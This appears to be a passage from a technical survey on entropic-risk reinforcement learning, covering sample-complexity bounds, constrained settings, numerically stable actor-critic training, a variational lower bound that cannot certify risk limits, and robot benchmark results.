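The exponential therefore hardly matters when βG is around 1 or less. It also matters less when large totals are possible but the distribution has a small κ. For example, a normally distributed cost with standard deviation 5 has a κ of only 0.28 at β = 0.1.

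### Which gaps recent work has closed

According to Essakine and Vernade, Fei and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for entropic risk that hold for a finite number of episodes in 2020. These bounds contained the factor (exp(3βH²) − 1)/(βH²). A year later, Fei and colleagues applied the Bellman equation directly to the exponentials and reduced the factor to (exp(βH) − 1)/(βH). For ten steps (H = 10) at β = 0.1, the factor falls from about 10¹² to 1.7.

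Recent papers bound the number of samples an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best. The table gives these bounds for small ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and X stands for exp(β/(1 − γ)), where 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon.

| Source of data | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator that can start from any state and action | SAX/(β²ε²) | SAX/(β²ε²(1 − γ)²) × the smaller of S and 1/(1 − γ)² |
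| Fixed dataset | SKX/(β²ε²(1 − γ)) | SKX/(β²ε²(1 − γ)²d) |
| Whole episodes of H steps | SAH exp(βG)/(β²ε²) | SAH exp(βG)/(β²ε²) |

Mortensen and Talebi proved the first bounds for learning with a simulator, using nested risk. Their algorithm samples every state and action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and solves the Bellman recursion for the estimated model. Their upper bound contained X², but their lower bound only X. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) closed this exponential gap by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the upper bound fell by a factor of 22,000. A gap that is polynomial in the horizon remains.

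A rough calculation shows how the extra exponential factor can arise. An error bound based only on the largest possible value of exp(βC) gives a relative error of about exp(βM)/√N, so N has to grow with exp(2βM). A bound based on the variance gives √(κ/N), and since κ grows only with exp(βM), so does the required N. Essakine and Vernade likewise trace the extra factor to loose error bounds.

**Fixed dataset.** In this setting, the agent cannot collect new data. The November 2026 paper by Bahrami and colleagues gives the first upper and lower bounds for this discounted problem. The coefficient K measures how badly the data cover the best policy's actions. With ten states, K is at least 10 if the best policy brakes hard on a wet road 10% of the time and such braking makes up 1% of the data. The two bounds have the same exponential factor, but the upper bound also contains 1/d, where d is the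 smallest share of time that the best policy spends in any state. If the policy visits all S states, d is at most 1/S, so the gap between the bounds can grow with the number of states.

An earlier offline method needed data covering what arbitrary policies would do under a range of altered dynamics. The newer algorithm only needs data covering the best policy. It lowers the estimated reward wherever data are scarce, which discourages unfamiliar actions.

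Whole episodes are the hardest way to collect data because the agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it. The best previous result, obtained by converting regret bounds, grew with exp(2βH). Essakine and Vernade reduce this to exp(βG) and prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm stops when the uncertainty in the exponential value is small relative to that value. On a toy problem with eight states, a version that never stops had lower regret than earlier algorithms, especially at high risk sensitivity.

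### What carries over to constraints

All these results are about optimising entropic risk. Mortensen and Talebi call constrained methods orthogonal to their setting, because a constraint does not change the definition of the return.

The reasoning behind the lower bounds still applies. At β = 0.1, a car that never crashes has a risk of 0, and one that crashes on one trip in 22,000 has a risk of 6.9 if each crash has a cost of 100. With a risk budget of 5, only the first car is acceptable. Telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 66,000 trips without a crash, whatever algorithm the designer uses.

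The upper bounds do not carry over to constrained problems, because these algorithms solve a single recursion for a single total, while a constrained problem has a separate reward and may need a policy with memory. The K^(3/4) bounds of Ghosh and Moharrami cover that case. A designer could still use one of the newer algorithms to minimise the safety cost alone. If the lowest achievable risk is at least ε below the budget, the resulting policy meets the constraint with high probability and can serve as a fallback.

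For the next-state condition, the exponential factor applies mainly to the number of simulated models, which are easier to generate than real data. An agent learning from whole episodes on a real system would have to experience the disasters. Essakine and Vernade's algorithm seeks out unfamiliar actions, so it should be run in a simulator. The offline algorithm avoids such actions, which makes it better suited to safety, but it needs existing data on the dangerous situations.

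### Training without explicit exponentials

Neural networks add a numerical problem to the statistical one. At β = 0.1, the exponential for a total cost of 1,000 is exp(100), which is too large for the standard 32-bit number format. Granados and Pacheco had numerical trouble even without a network. On a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff, the learned values at β = 10 exploded and the agent could not reach its goal.

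Their actor-critic method trains a network to output the logarithm x of the exponential value. If y is the logarithm of the training target, the gradient contains the factor

exp(x) × (exp(x) − exp(y))

The method factors out the larger exponential, which leaves a number between −1 and 1 in the brackets. It then subtracts a common constant from the exponents of the remaining factors across the batch and clips the results to between −5 and 5.

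In risk-averse training, the clipping limits the ratio between this factor's values for any two samples in a batch to at most exp(5), or about 148. This keeps the updates stable but limits the influence of the worst outcomes, so the network may understate the risk. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their measures may not stabilise training in every setting.

On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the method learned optimal policies at all four values of β tested, while a network that represented the exponential directly did so at only one.

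### Why a lower bound cannot certify a limit

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, avoid the exponential altogether. Their variational method uses the imagined opponent who changes the probabilities. In terms of cost, every distribution Q gives

R_β[C] ≥ E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/β

with equality only for the best Q. The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a pessimistic model of the dynamics and rewards to raise the right-hand side, and then trains the policy to lower it.

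The right-hand side never exceeds the true risk, so it can prove that a policy is over budget but not that it is within budget. For the crashing car at β = 0.05, an opponent who raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 30% gives a lower bound of 14.4, while the true risk is 18.1. With a budget of 16, the car would appear to pass even though it fails. With a budget of 10, the bound would prove that the car fails.

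Training a risk-averse policy has the same weakness, because it reduces a lower bound on the risk, which can fall while the true risk stays the same or rises. Granados and colleagues therefore note that their risk-averse version does not guarantee steady improvement. The pessimistic model also cannot change the policy's action probabilities, so for a randomised policy a gap between the bound and the true risk can remain even after perfect training.

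The experiments with continuous states omit the KL penalty from the value network's updates because it made training unstable and did not help to control risk sensitivity. Without it, the updates estimate the expected cost under the pessimistic model, which may be above or below the entropic risk. For the crashing car, this expected cost is 60 under the best Q and 10 under a Q with a 10% chance of a crash. For normally distributed noise and the best Q, dropping the penalty doubles the amount added for risk.

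A certificate instead requires an upper bound, such as the straight-line bound above with a confidence limit on the mean cost. A designer can use new test episodes to compute this bound for a policy from either method.

### How the two methods perform

Both papers test simulated robots whose reward has zero-mean noise added in part of the track, so a risk-averse robot should avoid that part. The table converts β to the convention used here.

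| | Exponential actor-critic | Variational method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots | Swimmer, Half-Cheetah, Ant | Inverted pendulum, Half-Cheetah, Swimmer, Ant |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 10 (7 for Ant) | 10 |
| Values of β tried | 0.0025, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.125, 0.25, 1 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 10 (5 for Ant) |

The baselines were a method that penalises the variance of the per-step reward, a method that penalises the Gini deviation (another measure of spread), and an earlier actor-critic that learns exponential values directly.

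The new exponential actor-critic beat the earlier one on every robot. It did about as well as the variance method overall, and better on Ant. In a separate pendulum test with a noise standard deviation of 1, it avoided the noisy region at β = 1 and kept a high return, while the earlier actor-critic learned poor policies. The variational method learned to avoid the noise with higher returns than the baselines. The variance method also avoided it, but had lower returns. Both papers present these results as plots, and neither compares the two new methods.

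The robot tasks are a weak test of entropic risk in particular, because a method that penalises variance can produce the same preference. The noise is normal, so the variance formula is exact, and at β = 0.05 each step in the noisy region adds a penalty of 2.5.

In one of the smaller tasks used to test the variational method, an agent moves with random errors inside a square. It earns up to 100 for leaving through the bottom edge, with more reward nearer the corners, and receives a penalty of 100 for leaving through a side. At β = 0.5 the agent mostly left near the middle of the bottom edge, while an almost risk-neutral agent usually left closer to the corners.

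Both papers measure average return and the share of time spent in the noisy region, not the entropic risk of the final policies. Each evaluation on the robots uses 20 episodes, so a disaster that happens in 1 of every 100 episodes would not appear in 82% of evaluations.
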